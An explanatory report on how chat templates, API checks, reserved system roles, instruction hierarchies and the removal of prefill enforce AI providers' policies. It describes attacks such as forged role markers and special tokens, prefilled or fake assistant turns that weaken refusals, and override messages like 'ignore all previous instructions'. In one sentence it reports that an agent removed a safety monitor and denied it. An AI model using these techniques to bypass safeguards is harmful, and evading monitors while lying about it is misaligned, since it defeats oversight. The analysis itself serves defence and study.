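# Chat Templates and API Input Formats as a Means of Enforcing AI Policy

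## How a request becomes the text a model reads, and who controls each step

A chat template is a rule that turns a conversation into the single piece of text a language model reads. Few users see one. They type into an app, which passes a list of messages to the model and returns its answer. The model usually runs on another company's computers, and the app reaches it through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. That company can refuse, rewrite, add to or filter the request, and it can do the same with the answer. AI companies use these steps to enforce their policies on who may instruct the model, what customers may ask for and what the model may produce.

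OpenAI, Alibaba, Mistral and others publish the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of some of their models, and anyone with the hardware can run them. Whoever does so controls all of the steps above and can skip any of them. So how much power a provider (the company that trained the model) gets from the input format depends on which step implements a rule and who runs that step.

### One request, step by step

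A language model takes a sequence of tokens and continues it. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, represented as a number. Hugging Face, which runs the largest repository of open-weight models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that even a chat with many messages reaches the model as one sequence, and the model's reply is what comes next.

Suppose a company, usually called the deployer, runs a cooking app on top of someone else's model. It has written a standing instruction, called the system prompt: "Answer only questions about cooking." A user of the app types "How long should I boil an egg?" The app packs both into a request in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The request names a model and contains a list of two messages, each with a role field that identifies its source and a content field that holds its text. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for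 GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* showed a request in this format when OpenAI opened its chat models to developers. The usual roles are system, user and assistant (the model itself), often with another for the results of tools that the model calls. In OpenAI's newer interface, the deployer's instructions have the role "developer", according to OpenAI's *Text generation*.

If the user asks a second question, the app sends the whole conversation again. Anthropic's *Messages examples* explains that the API keeps no memory between requests, so the customer supplies the full history every time. It also explains that the earlier assistant messages in that history need not have come from Anthropic's model. The customer can write them, and so controls the whole history, including the model's supposed answers.

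When the request arrives, the provider's server checks its structure. Anthropic's server merges consecutive user messages into one. Some of its models let a customer end the list of messages with the first words of the model's answer, a technique known as prefill, and continue from there. If a model doesn't support prefill, the server rejects the request with error 400, the web's standard code for a bad request. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, runs different checks. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, its API fixes the values of two settings that control randomness in the model's word choice and verifies that the customer has sent back the model's earlier reasoning. None of these checks depends on what the messages mean, so a question about explosives would pass them as easily as the egg question.

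A content filter can check the request next. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models through its Azure cloud, and its *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a default filter for four categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filter checks the prompt and later the model's answer, and it blocks text it rates at medium severity or above.

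The chat template then formats the request. Alibaba's Qwen models use a public format, and Qwen's *Key Concepts* explains the function of every marker in it. The two main special tokens mark the start and end of each turn. In this format, the cooking request becomes the following sequence.

| Order | What stands in the sequence | Type | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start marker | Special token | Opens a turn |
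| 2 | The word "system" and a line break | Ordinary text | Names the role |
| 3 | "Answer only questions about cooking." | Ordinary text | The deployer's instruction |
| 4 | End marker, then a line break | Special token, then ordinary text | Closes the turn |
| 5 | Start marker | Special token | Opens the next turn |
| 6 | The word "user" and a line break | Ordinary text | Names the role |
| 7 | "How long should I boil an egg?" | Ordinary text | The user's question |
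| 8 | End marker, then a line break | Special token, then ordinary text | Closes the turn |
| 9 | Start marker | Special token | Opens the turn that the model will fill |
| 10 | The word "assistant" and a line break | Ordinary text | Names the role under which the model writes |

Qwen has another special token that separates documents during training and isn't used in ordinary requests. Qwen3 doesn't add a default system message, so rows 1 to 4 are absent if the deployer doesn't write one.

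Rows 9 and 10 open the assistant's turn, which signals that a reply is due. Hugging Face warns that without them, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts an attempt to run Moonshot's published Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The software successfully read 218 of more than 1,200 expected tool calls, mainly because vLLM had dropped the setting that adds the opening of the assistant's turn. That fault and a second one introduced errors into the text the model received. A third affected how vLLM read the output, causing it to discard tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the expected pattern.

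The model now writes its answer token by token and finishes with an end marker, which signals the server to stop. A model that reasons before answering puts its reasoning between separate markers. The server separates the reasoning from the answer, removes the markers, runs any filter on the result, and returns it to the app as JSON.

A provider can also add text that the customer never wrote. Asimov Addendum's essay *Chat Templates* lists what the template for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models inserts, including the current date, the model's knowledge cutoff and reasoning settings. Templates can also change a message's role. The gpt-oss template turns the customer's "system" message into a "developer" message, and Qwen's template presents tool results as a special kind of user message. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* shows a rendered conversation that ends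 with an empty pair of reasoning markers inside the assistant's turn. The template begins the assistant's turn itself so that the model skips its reasoning and starts on the reply.

### Why the markers work

The template is a short script that loops over the messages and joins strings together. Nothing in it compels a model to do anything. The markers matter because the provider trained the model on text that contained them, and because whoever runs the server controls who can write them.

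Training affects which chat format a model handles well. This is easiest to see in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which come from the same base model (one trained on plain text and not yet adapted for chat). Their developers tuned them on different formats, and Hugging Face notes that each would do drastically worse with the other's markers. According to Qwen's documentation, its base models "do not know" the template. Asimov Addendum reports that Llama 2 scored 53.1% on a benchmark with its template and 46.29% without it.

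Roles are also a product of training. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed the same arithmetic error, that 5 times 16 is 96, under different role labels while keeping the rest of the prompt constant. The label affected whether models openly flagged the mistake. Safety behaviour changes with the format too. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed the template piece by piece and tested models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The format substantially affected how much safety the retrained models had lost compared with the originals, but no single piece of the template accounted for the loss, and the effect of removing role labels varied between models. A provider that uses a role label to enforce a policy is therefore relying on learned behaviour that may weaken when the surrounding format changes.

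Special tokens are supposed to determine who wrote each part of the text, but *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models also rely on writing style and on text that merely resembles the real structure.

The server controls who can produce a genuine marker. In Mistral's earliest format, the markers were ordinary strings, so a user could type them into a message and break the template. According to Mistral's *Control Tokens*, the company fixed this by adding new tokens during fine-tuning that exist only as numbers, which the software inserts directly. If a user types a marker's visible name, the software converts it into several ordinary tokens that spell out the name.

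That protection holds only if the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats the typed name of a special token as ordinary text. Many tokenizers convert it into the special token instead. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, passed on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared this conversion to the flaw that lets attackers insert database commands through a web form. On a hosted service, the provider decides how the tokenizer treats such text. People who run the model on their own computers can give it any sequence of token numbers directly.

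Role names in the Qwen format are ordinary text, so the format accepts any role. A provider that wants to reserve a role for itself therefore cannot rely on the template alone. The server has to refuse requests that use the reserved name, and the model has to have learned what the name means.

### From ChatML to templates that ship with the model

Qwen's format descends from Chat Markup Language (ChatML), which OpenAI made public in March 2023. OpenAI's earlier models had taken plain text, but its chat models took a list of messages, which the server rendered as ChatML. OpenAI presented the format partly as a security measure in its documentation, which survives in a copy saved by the GitHub user edwardzjl, *openai's chat markup language* (2023). ChatML marks the source of each piece of text, so a model could tell the developer's instructions from the user's. OpenAI hoped that this would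 help to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the input. It also warned that writing the whole conversation as one raw string would let users forge the markers.

At the launch, OpenAI also made a change unrelated to markers. It stopped requiring a review before a customer's product could go live, and credited better automated monitoring. Without that one-time check, the company relied more on checks that could run on the traffic itself.

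The ChatML page had told developers to expect that they could write the format directly, but for most models they never could. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* says that Azure customers could write raw ChatML only for one early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and could reach GPT-4 only through a structured list of messages. In August 2023, as Asimov Addendum recounts, OpenAI announced that it would stop documenting changes to the format. The file later disappeared from OpenAI's Python library. When a developer, hanchung.lee, asked on the company's forum when an update would appear, OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick answered that there were no current plans to publish the file again. As a result, only OpenAI's server wrote the markers on OpenAI's service.

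Makers of open-weight models had meanwhile copied ChatML or invented their own formats. A model that receives the wrong format performs worse without raising an error, and the person running it may never learn why. To address this, Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) announced on October 3, 2023 that each model's files would carry the template alongside the tokenizer, written in a small scripting language called Jinja. Before that, the format was in the code of Hugging Face's software library, with one version per family of models. Hugging Face considered imposing a single standard but decided it was too late, since several important models already depended on incompatible formats. It recommended ChatML to anyone starting fresh.

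According to the announcement, a template can contain checks and logic as well as formatting. A provider could, in principle, write a rule into the template and publish it with the weights. But Hugging Face said it designed the system so that users could change the template freely, and they can remove such a rule by editing a text file.

OpenAI later published a format again when it released Harmony for gpt-oss. When Asimov Addendum described the release, Anthropic and other leading developers still kept their formats private.

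### Three kinds of control

People often speak of "the format" as if it were one lever. It involves at least three, and they fail in different ways.

Format checks limit what a request can express. If the server returns an error for every message list that ends in a half-written answer, no customer can use prefill there, however they word the request. The check is ordinary code and gives the same result each time. Because it does not examine meaning, it can block a technique like this but not detect a forbidden subject.

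Roles affect the model's behavior because the provider trains it to give more weight to some role labels than to others when instructions conflict. This training can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for. The cooking app depends on it because no server code detects that a question about tax law is off topic. But the training only creates a tendency, and a persistent or lucky user may find a phrasing that defeats it.

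Moderation hooks are points in the path where a filter, often a smaller model called a classifier, reads the request or the answer and lets it through, blocks it or sends it elsewhere. The filter takes meaning into account and can stop an answer that the main model would have given. It sometimes blocks acceptable text or lets through text it should block, and it protects only the traffic that passes through it.

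Who holds each of these depends on where the model runs.

| | Hosted by the provider | Open weights, run by a host | Open weights, run at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a request can express | Provider | Host, which may leave the choice to its customer | Whoever runs the model |
| What the model has learned to obey | Provider | Provider, until someone retrains the weights | Provider, until someone retrains the weights |
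| What gets inspected | Provider, which may share the task with the deployer | Host, which may let its customer switch filters off | Nobody, unless the person running the model installs a filter |

The middle column, which covers companies that run someone else's model and sell access to it, varies the most. vLLM can accept a template inside a request, but Red Hat's *vLLM server usage* shows that by default it ignores that template and uses the one the server's operator chose. A host that keeps this default closely resembles a provider. FriendliAI (2025) lets customers upload their own template when they set up a dedicated endpoint, a private copy of the model on the host's machines. Microsoft applies its content filter by default but lets the customer turn it off for each deployment. Customers who reach the model through an interface other than the one Microsoft intends get no filter unless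 they add it themselves.

The company that trained the model can do little about any of this. Moonshot found wide differences between its own API and other companies' services running the same Kimi weights. It responded with a public test suite, early access for hosts and a promised leaderboard, which can persuade hosts but not compel them. On its own API, Moonshot rejects requests with the wrong settings. Moonshot was concerned with quality rather than misuse, and most hosts presumably want their service to work well. A developer that wanted hosts to enforce an unpopular restriction would have the same tools but less goodwill from hosts.

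Someone who runs a model at home can replace its chat template. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a user's rewrite for several recent Qwen models, is a single file that works in most of the popular programs for running models locally. The user wanted to fix bugs in the official templates, and nothing suggests an interest in evading policy, but removing a restriction from a template would take the same steps.

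### Five questions to ask of any restriction

How much force a restriction of this sort has comes down to five questions:

1. What does the rule require of the request or the answer?
2. Where does the check happen: in the server's code, in a filter, or in the model's trained behaviour?
3. Who can lift it?
4. What evidence shows that it works?
5. Does it survive publication of the weights?

Moonshot allows its Kimi K2 model to call only the tools that the customer listed in the current request. A component of Moonshot's server called the Enforcer applies this rule while the model is writing, by blocking any token at each step that would lead to an undeclared tool. Only Moonshot, not its customers, can lift the rule.

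In the vLLM comparison, the model made 1,286 tool calls on Moonshot's own API in a benchmark of 4,000 requests, and all of them fitted the required form. On vLLM, which had no Enforcer, 318 of 1,325 calls did not, even after engineers had repaired the template. The engineer who investigated found that the model was calling tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not offered in the current request. The Enforcer may not explain the whole difference, because Moonshot's API also cleans up the conversation history before the model sees it, for instance by renaming old tool calls to match the expected pattern. But that cleanup alone probably doesn't explain why nearly a quarter of calls failed on vLLM and none failed on Moonshot's API.

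The public release of Kimi K2 did not include the means of enforcing the rule. Anyone who downloaded the model received the weights and the template, but the Enforcer stayed on Moonshot's server. Moonshot's engineers have been working with the vLLM project to build an equivalent, which each host will be free to leave switched off.

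## OpenAI's reserved system role and the ranking of instructions

Moonshot's Enforcer blocks an undeclared tool call regardless of what the model would otherwise have written. OpenAI's restriction on roles includes no comparable control over the model's output. The server determines who can write under the system label, but OpenAI relies on training to make the model treat the labels as ranks.

### Who may write as "system"

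When OpenAI opened its chat models to developers in 2023, developers wrote the system message, and the cooking app's instruction would have gone there. OpenAI has since reserved the system role for itself. Developers can still send a message labelled "system", but OpenAI's newer models receive it as a "developer" message.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, defines message roles by who writes the messages. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages usually from the company building the application, and user messages from that company's users. Developers may send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, a list that omits system messages. OpenAI may insert system messages, and a developer might not know that they are there or what they contain.

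The reserved role lets OpenAI vary its rules without retraining the model, for example between products or according to a user's age. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to never using system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in ChatGPT and its other first-party products. Outsiders have to take this largely on trust, since they usually can't read the messages.

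The restriction only stops developers and users from sending messages with OpenAI's rank. The server can't check whether the text in a developer message came from the developer, so if the cooking app mistakenly pastes a user's question into that message, the question gets the developer's rank. OpenAI acknowledges that the model also can't determine whether the user is someone other than the developer. For example, a hobbyist may write both messages and so have both ranks.

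### The levels of authority

OpenAI assigns a level of authority to every section of the Model Spec and to every message in a conversation. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. The October 2025 version had these levels:

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who or what can override them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody | Don't reproduce a protected book in full |
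| System | The Model Spec, OpenAI's policies or a system message | OpenAI, through a system message | A rule that applies only to younger users |
| Developer | The developer's messages, and some defaults in the Model Spec | Root and system instructions | Steer customers towards Acme's products |
| User | The user's messages, and some defaults in the Model Spec | Any higher level; for the defaults, also an explicit request from the user | Stay objective |
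| Guideline | The Model Spec | Any higher level, or merely the context | Don't swear |
| No authority | Tool results, earlier assistant messages, quoted text | These carry no instructions unless a higher level delegates authority to them | A command hidden in a web page |

OpenAI calls the root and system levels hard rules, because neither developers nor users can override them. The rest are mostly defaults. A user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing, but only an explicit request can override a user-level default such as objectivity. OpenAI says it tries to keep the hard rules few and give developers a lot of freedom. It expects that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors.

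Root rules outrank even OpenAI's own system messages. In one Model Spec example, a system message states that the model is in "safety testing mode" and must ignore all safety policies. The model should still refuse a request that a root rule forbids. OpenAI says that models without such limits can be useful for safety testing, but it doesn't want a message to turn a public model into one. This ranking also limits the damage if someone forges a system message.

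The model learns OpenAI's strictest rules, the root rules, in training, so they don't need to appear in any message. OpenAI uses the reserved system role for the rules one level down, which it wants to be able to change.

To apply the ranking, the model collects every instruction that might be relevant. It then discards any that conflicts with a higher-ranked one, any that a later message of the same rank replaces, and any that looks like a mistake. It also discards an instruction that conflicts only with the evident purpose of a higher-ranked one. For example, if a developer sets up a recipe assistant and a user asks for the latest sports news, the model should steer the user back to cooking, even though the developer never mentioned sports.

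### A student, a tutor and a garden

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, write the ranking as a formula. Start with $B_0$, the set of all possible answers. Go through the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. For each role $i$, let $C_i$ be the set of answers that satisfy its instructions. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

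Each role may narrow the set of acceptable answers, but if its instructions would leave nothing, the model ignores them.

The Model Spec illustrates this with a maths tutor that a developer has set up for a ninth-grade student. The developer has told the model to give hints, never the answer or the full solution. The student then tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve a problem step by step.

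1. Suppose that OpenAI's system message contains nothing relevant. Every answer remains acceptable, so $B_1 = B_0$.
2. The developer's instruction removes every answer that gives the dimensions (5 by 8 metres) or the complete working. $B_2$ contains only hints, questions and the like.
3. The student wants an answer from the set that step 2 removed. The intersection is empty, so $B_3 = B_2$ and the request has no effect.

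The model should therefore help without solving the problem, for instance by asking the student to turn the description into an equation. If the developer had not mentioned hints, step 2 would have removed nothing and the student would be entitled to the full solution.

The formula is cruder than the behaviour OpenAI describes because, taken literally, it discards everything a role asks for when not all of it can be satisfied. In the Model Spec's example, the model keeps the compatible part of the request and offers to work through the problem step by step with the student. The formula also works only if someone has already decided which answers belong in which set. In practice, the model has to judge whether "try a width of 5" is a hint or the answer, and a clever user will look for ambiguous cases like this.

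### What changed on October 29, 2026

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models take more consequential actions than before and need good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and taking care. The ranking of instructions now falls under faithfulness, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

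The ranking itself barely changed. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Model Spec still the only source of root instructions. The changes were mostly in which rule sits where:

- The explanation of what root rules are for now puts less emphasis on physical harm and on protecting the chain of command, and more on exposing private information and breaking the law. Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse.
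- The section on controlling side effects, such as deleted files or unwanted purchases, moved from root level to user level. A user can now explicitly waive it, though the practical difference may be small given what users could already authorise.
- One rule about side effects is still at root level. The model should treat them as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

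A new section on human oversight tells the model to stay correctable and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). OpenAI had a recent reason to care about this, since it had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

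Models increasingly infer what a user likes from past conversations and stored files. KIberblick reports that such an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank, a rule that may be the most useful addition for developers. If the cooking app's developer asks for metric units, the model must use them even if it has inferred that this user prefers cups and ounces.

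The new emphasis on intent is in slight tension with a strict ranking of instructions, because a model that looks for what people really want can more easily explain away what they wrote. OpenAI evidently saw this problem, since the passages Mowshowitz quotes warn against a model that substitutes its own judgment for the user's. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already decided not to send it.

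OpenAI repeated in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. It had explained why in its March account of the document. Training can lag behind a new version, since OpenAI usually writes for where it expects its models to be up to three months later. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation.

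### Training the ranking

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking instructions in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), and the paper's title is now used as a name for the ranking in general. They ranked the system message first, then the user, then the results of tools. OpenAI later added the developer rank. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues trained a model on examples in which it should follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with the higher ones and ignore those that conflict. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

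Guo and colleagues give three reasons why it is hard to teach models to follow the ranking reliably. A model may fail a test because the task was too difficult rather than because it got the ranking wrong. Many conflicts are matters of opinion, so another model has to grade the answers, and the model in training can learn to fool the grader. The model can also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever it sees the word "password", which would pass many tests but make it useless to anyone with a legitimate question about passwords.

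The IH-Challenge dataset is designed to avoid all three. Its tasks are easy, such as including the word "kiwi", writing only valid JSON, or never revealing a certain PIN. A short Python program can check each answer, whatever the lower-ranked message contains. Some tasks combine two to six such rules. Others involve requests that look forbidden but aren't, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. The model fails these tasks if it refuses.

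A second model, without safety training, writes the attack that makes up the other half of each example. Given the high-ranked instruction, it writes a message meant to make the first model break that instruction. It tests the message on the current version of the first model and revises it based on the score, until it stops or reaches its limit on attempts. OpenAI then puts the final message into the task, samples several answers from the first model, scores them with the Python program and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the attacker always works against the latest version, the attacks get harder as the model improves.

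Leaving out the tasks that punish refusal made the model worse overall. Its robustness score rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its score on the tests for needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how the system and user messages relate before they answer. Guo and colleagues object that this approach uses harder tasks and fixed attacks, and is more prone to needless refusals. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* starts with two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each, producing one right and one wrong answer without anyone having to judge them.

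*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attempts five ranks of instructions, each with its own markers. The model is first trained on about 10,000 examples to recognise the new markers, then on about 8,700 more to obey the ranking. The second set covers conflicts between all ten pairs of ranks.

### How well it holds

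Independent tests in 2025 found that models didn't reliably follow the ranking of instructions. Zhang and colleagues built IHEval, a benchmark of 3,538 examples in nine tasks, to compare how models performed when instructions of different rank agreed and when they conflicted. Every model did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues gave six leading models simple contradictory instructions about format. Putting one in the system message and the other in the user message didn't reliably determine which one the models followed. Presenting an instruction as the view of an expert or of the majority influenced the models more than the system and user roles did.

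Those results are old for this field, and OpenAI's figures from March 2026 are considerably better. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small model from 2025, on IH-Challenge. The trained model resolved an average of 94.1% of conflicts correctly across 16 tests, compared with the original model's 84.1%. The table shows some individual results. TensorTrust, RealGuardrails, System IFEval and CyberSecEval 2 come from outside OpenAI, although OpenAI ran them here. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu et al., 2025) introduced RealGuardrails and System IFEval.

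| Test | Conflict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal conversations | System and user | 84% | 95% |
| OpenAI's internal conversations | Developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI's internal conversations | System and developer | 86% | 86% |
| TensorTrust (attacks from an online game) | System and user | 86% | 94% |
| TensorTrust | Developer and user | 76% | 91% |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten cases | System and user | 82% | 89% |
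| System IFEval | System and user | 92% | 96% |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | Commands planted in tool results | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Ranking conflicts and planted commands | 88% | 91% |

The third row matters most for the reserved role because it measures whether the model follows OpenAI's instructions when they conflict with the developer's. Training didn't improve this. After training, the model was better at following developers over users than at following OpenAI over developers. These conversations came from people who were trying to break earlier models, so failures in ordinary use are presumably much rarer than 14%. That lower rate may not apply to developers who are trying to get around OpenAI's rules.

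On TensorTrust, a password test, the model before training resisted 86% of attacks on an instruction in the system message but only 76% of attacks on one in the developer message. A developer whose "system" message is given the developer label may therefore have lost some protection. Training narrowed the gap to three points, and on another password test the model's resistance was almost the same under both labels even before training.

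Fixed tests overstate a defence's strength because real attackers adapt. OpenAI therefore hired 127 people across the United States to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. Each combination of model and task type had a bounty, usually $510, which the successful attackers shared. The attackers broke the original GPT-5-Mini in 36.2% of their assigned tasks and the retrained one in 11.7%. Adding a second copy of the model to check each answer for violations lowered this to 7.1%. About one in 67 individual attempts succeeded against the original model, one in 250 against the retrained model, and one in 500 against the retrained model with the checker.

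When OpenAI instead trained an attacking model against the retrained GPT-5-Mini, whose weights it held fixed, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing, though more slowly with the checker. The retraining also modestly reduced GPT-5-Mini's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in a comparison of chat answers, from 71% to 66%.

### Anthropic's mid-conversation system messages

OpenAI had closed the system role to its customers. In May 2026 Anthropic instead expanded its customers' use of the role by letting them insert system messages in the middle of a conversation, subject to rules about their placement.

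OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes differ less in practice than in name. OpenAI's customers can put developer messages anywhere in the list, and when two messages of the same rank conflict, the later one overrides the earlier. Under either scheme, a coding assistant could tell the model halfway through a job that it may now read files but not change them. The main difference is what the model can infer about a message's author from the word "system", which means OpenAI in OpenAI's scheme but may mean a customer in Anthropic's.

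A server can enforce placement rules without exception because they are format checks, but it can't use them to establish where the text in a message came from. If an app copies part of a web page into a mid-conversation system message, the page's author gets the customer's authority, even if the message is correctly placed. OpenAI's customers run the same risk with developer messages.

### What the server can guarantee

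The server can prevent customers from writing under the system label, but it can't make the model give that label priority. That depends on training, as Guo and colleagues' experiment shows. The experiment kept the roles the same and changed only the model's weights, and the model's accuracy on conflicts between developer and user rose from 83% to 95%. The five-rank project supports the same conclusion, since its new markers needed thousands of training examples before the model could use them.

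An attacker can also try to imitate the system label. One of the attacks in OpenAI's tests puts a fake system message, which claims to give the attacker authority, inside a user message. The server still labels the text correctly as user input, but the attack works when the model gives more weight to the text's appearance than to its label, which is the weakness that Edelman and colleagues found. Training on IH-Challenge made the model significantly more robust to this attack, even though the training did not include it.

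The reserved role can be useful even if a model follows the trained ranking imperfectly. The best evidence for this concerns safety rules. The researchers put a written safety policy in the system message and gave the models difficult requests typical of real use. The original GPT-5-Mini behaved unsafely in 6.6% of cases and the retrained version in 0.7%, with no loss of helpfulness. A provider whose model respects the ranking can change its safety policy by editing the system message instead of retraining the model.

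Reserving the system role does help enforce OpenAI's policy. If developers could write system messages too, they could contradict that policy with a message of equal rank, and under the Model Spec the later message would win. Because the role is reserved, they must instead persuade the model to disobey a higher-ranked message, which is harder, though not hard enough, judging by the figures above.

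How much this matters depends on how much harm a single failure does. A maths tutor that gives away the answer in one attempt out of 250 is still a good tutor. For instructions on building a weapon, the same rate would be far too high if there were no other barrier, because an attacker can try 250 times and pass on whatever works. OpenAI also monitors use and enforces separate usage policies, and it describes the Model Spec as one part of a layered defence.

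GPT-5-Mini is well behind the models that OpenAI now sells, so its scores probably understate what the best current models can do. They are still the most detailed public figures for OpenAI's ranking. The model followed the higher-ranked instruction roughly 95% of the time when a user contradicted a developer in a conversation chosen to be difficult, and 86% of the time when a developer contradicted OpenAI.

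## Anthropic's withdrawal of prefilled answers in Claude 4.6

OpenAI relies on training to make its models rank instructions, whereas Anthropic enforces a different restriction in server code. Since February 2026, Anthropic's servers have rejected any request to its new Claude models if the request ends with a partly written answer for the model to continue.

### What developers used prefill for

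Anthropic used to recommend prefill. Its developer guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* gives an example in which a user asks for Claude's favourite colour and the developer has already written the start of the answer, ending "it would be green because", so that Claude only has to supply the reason.

Developers often used prefilling to get a fixed format. A program that expects JSON may fail if the answer starts with a friendly sentence, and a prefilled opening brace made Claude skip that sentence. For role-play, the guide suggested prefilling the character's name in square brackets to keep Claude in character during long conversations. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* mentions other uses, such as resuming an interrupted answer, repeating a reminder, or getting past a refusal that the developer considered unnecessary.

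People have also used prefill to weaken justified refusals. A format check can't separate these requests from the honest ones, because both end with a half-written assistant message.

### An error instead of an answer

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and its *Claude Platform release notes* covered the change in one sentence: the model "does not support prefilling assistant messages". The API returns error 400 for requests that include a prefilled answer. Sonnet 4.6 followed on February 17 with the same rule, and Anthropic has applied it to its models ever since, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

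Older models still accept prefill, so existing applications kept working until their developers switched models. Developers will eventually have to switch, because Anthropic retires its old models. It retired Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August. The 4.5 generation is the last that accepts prefill.

Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude, through their Bedrock and Vertex AI platforms, and the rule applies there too. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a fix that Agno, a framework for building AI agents, needed on each of these routes. Customers therefore can't get prefill back by buying Claude from another company. But whoever runs an open-weight model such as gpt-oss can still write the start of its answer.

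The rule covers only the last message. Customers can still include complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation, even ones that Claude never wrote, and these can also weaken refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes this technique as less powerful than prefilling the current answer. Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to it, though slightly less than Opus 4.5. Banning it would be much harder, because every follow-up question is sent with earlier assistant messages and the server would have to establish who wrote them.

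### Why the start of an answer matters

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known explanation. It studied 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, which are small and old by today's standards, and found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of the answer, which it called shallow safety alignment.

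On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then tested base models, which had no safety training. Starting the models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that a response beginning as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training could achieve most of its measured effect by changing only the opening.

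To see whether it had done so, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model along a set of harmful answers. At each position $k$ they calculated

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero if the two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as they differ. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

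A model can look safe with training this shallow because of how probabilities multiply. If $h$ is a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by reducing only the chance that the model starts one. In the extreme case, the model would still be certain to finish the harmful answer if something else supplied its first token. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

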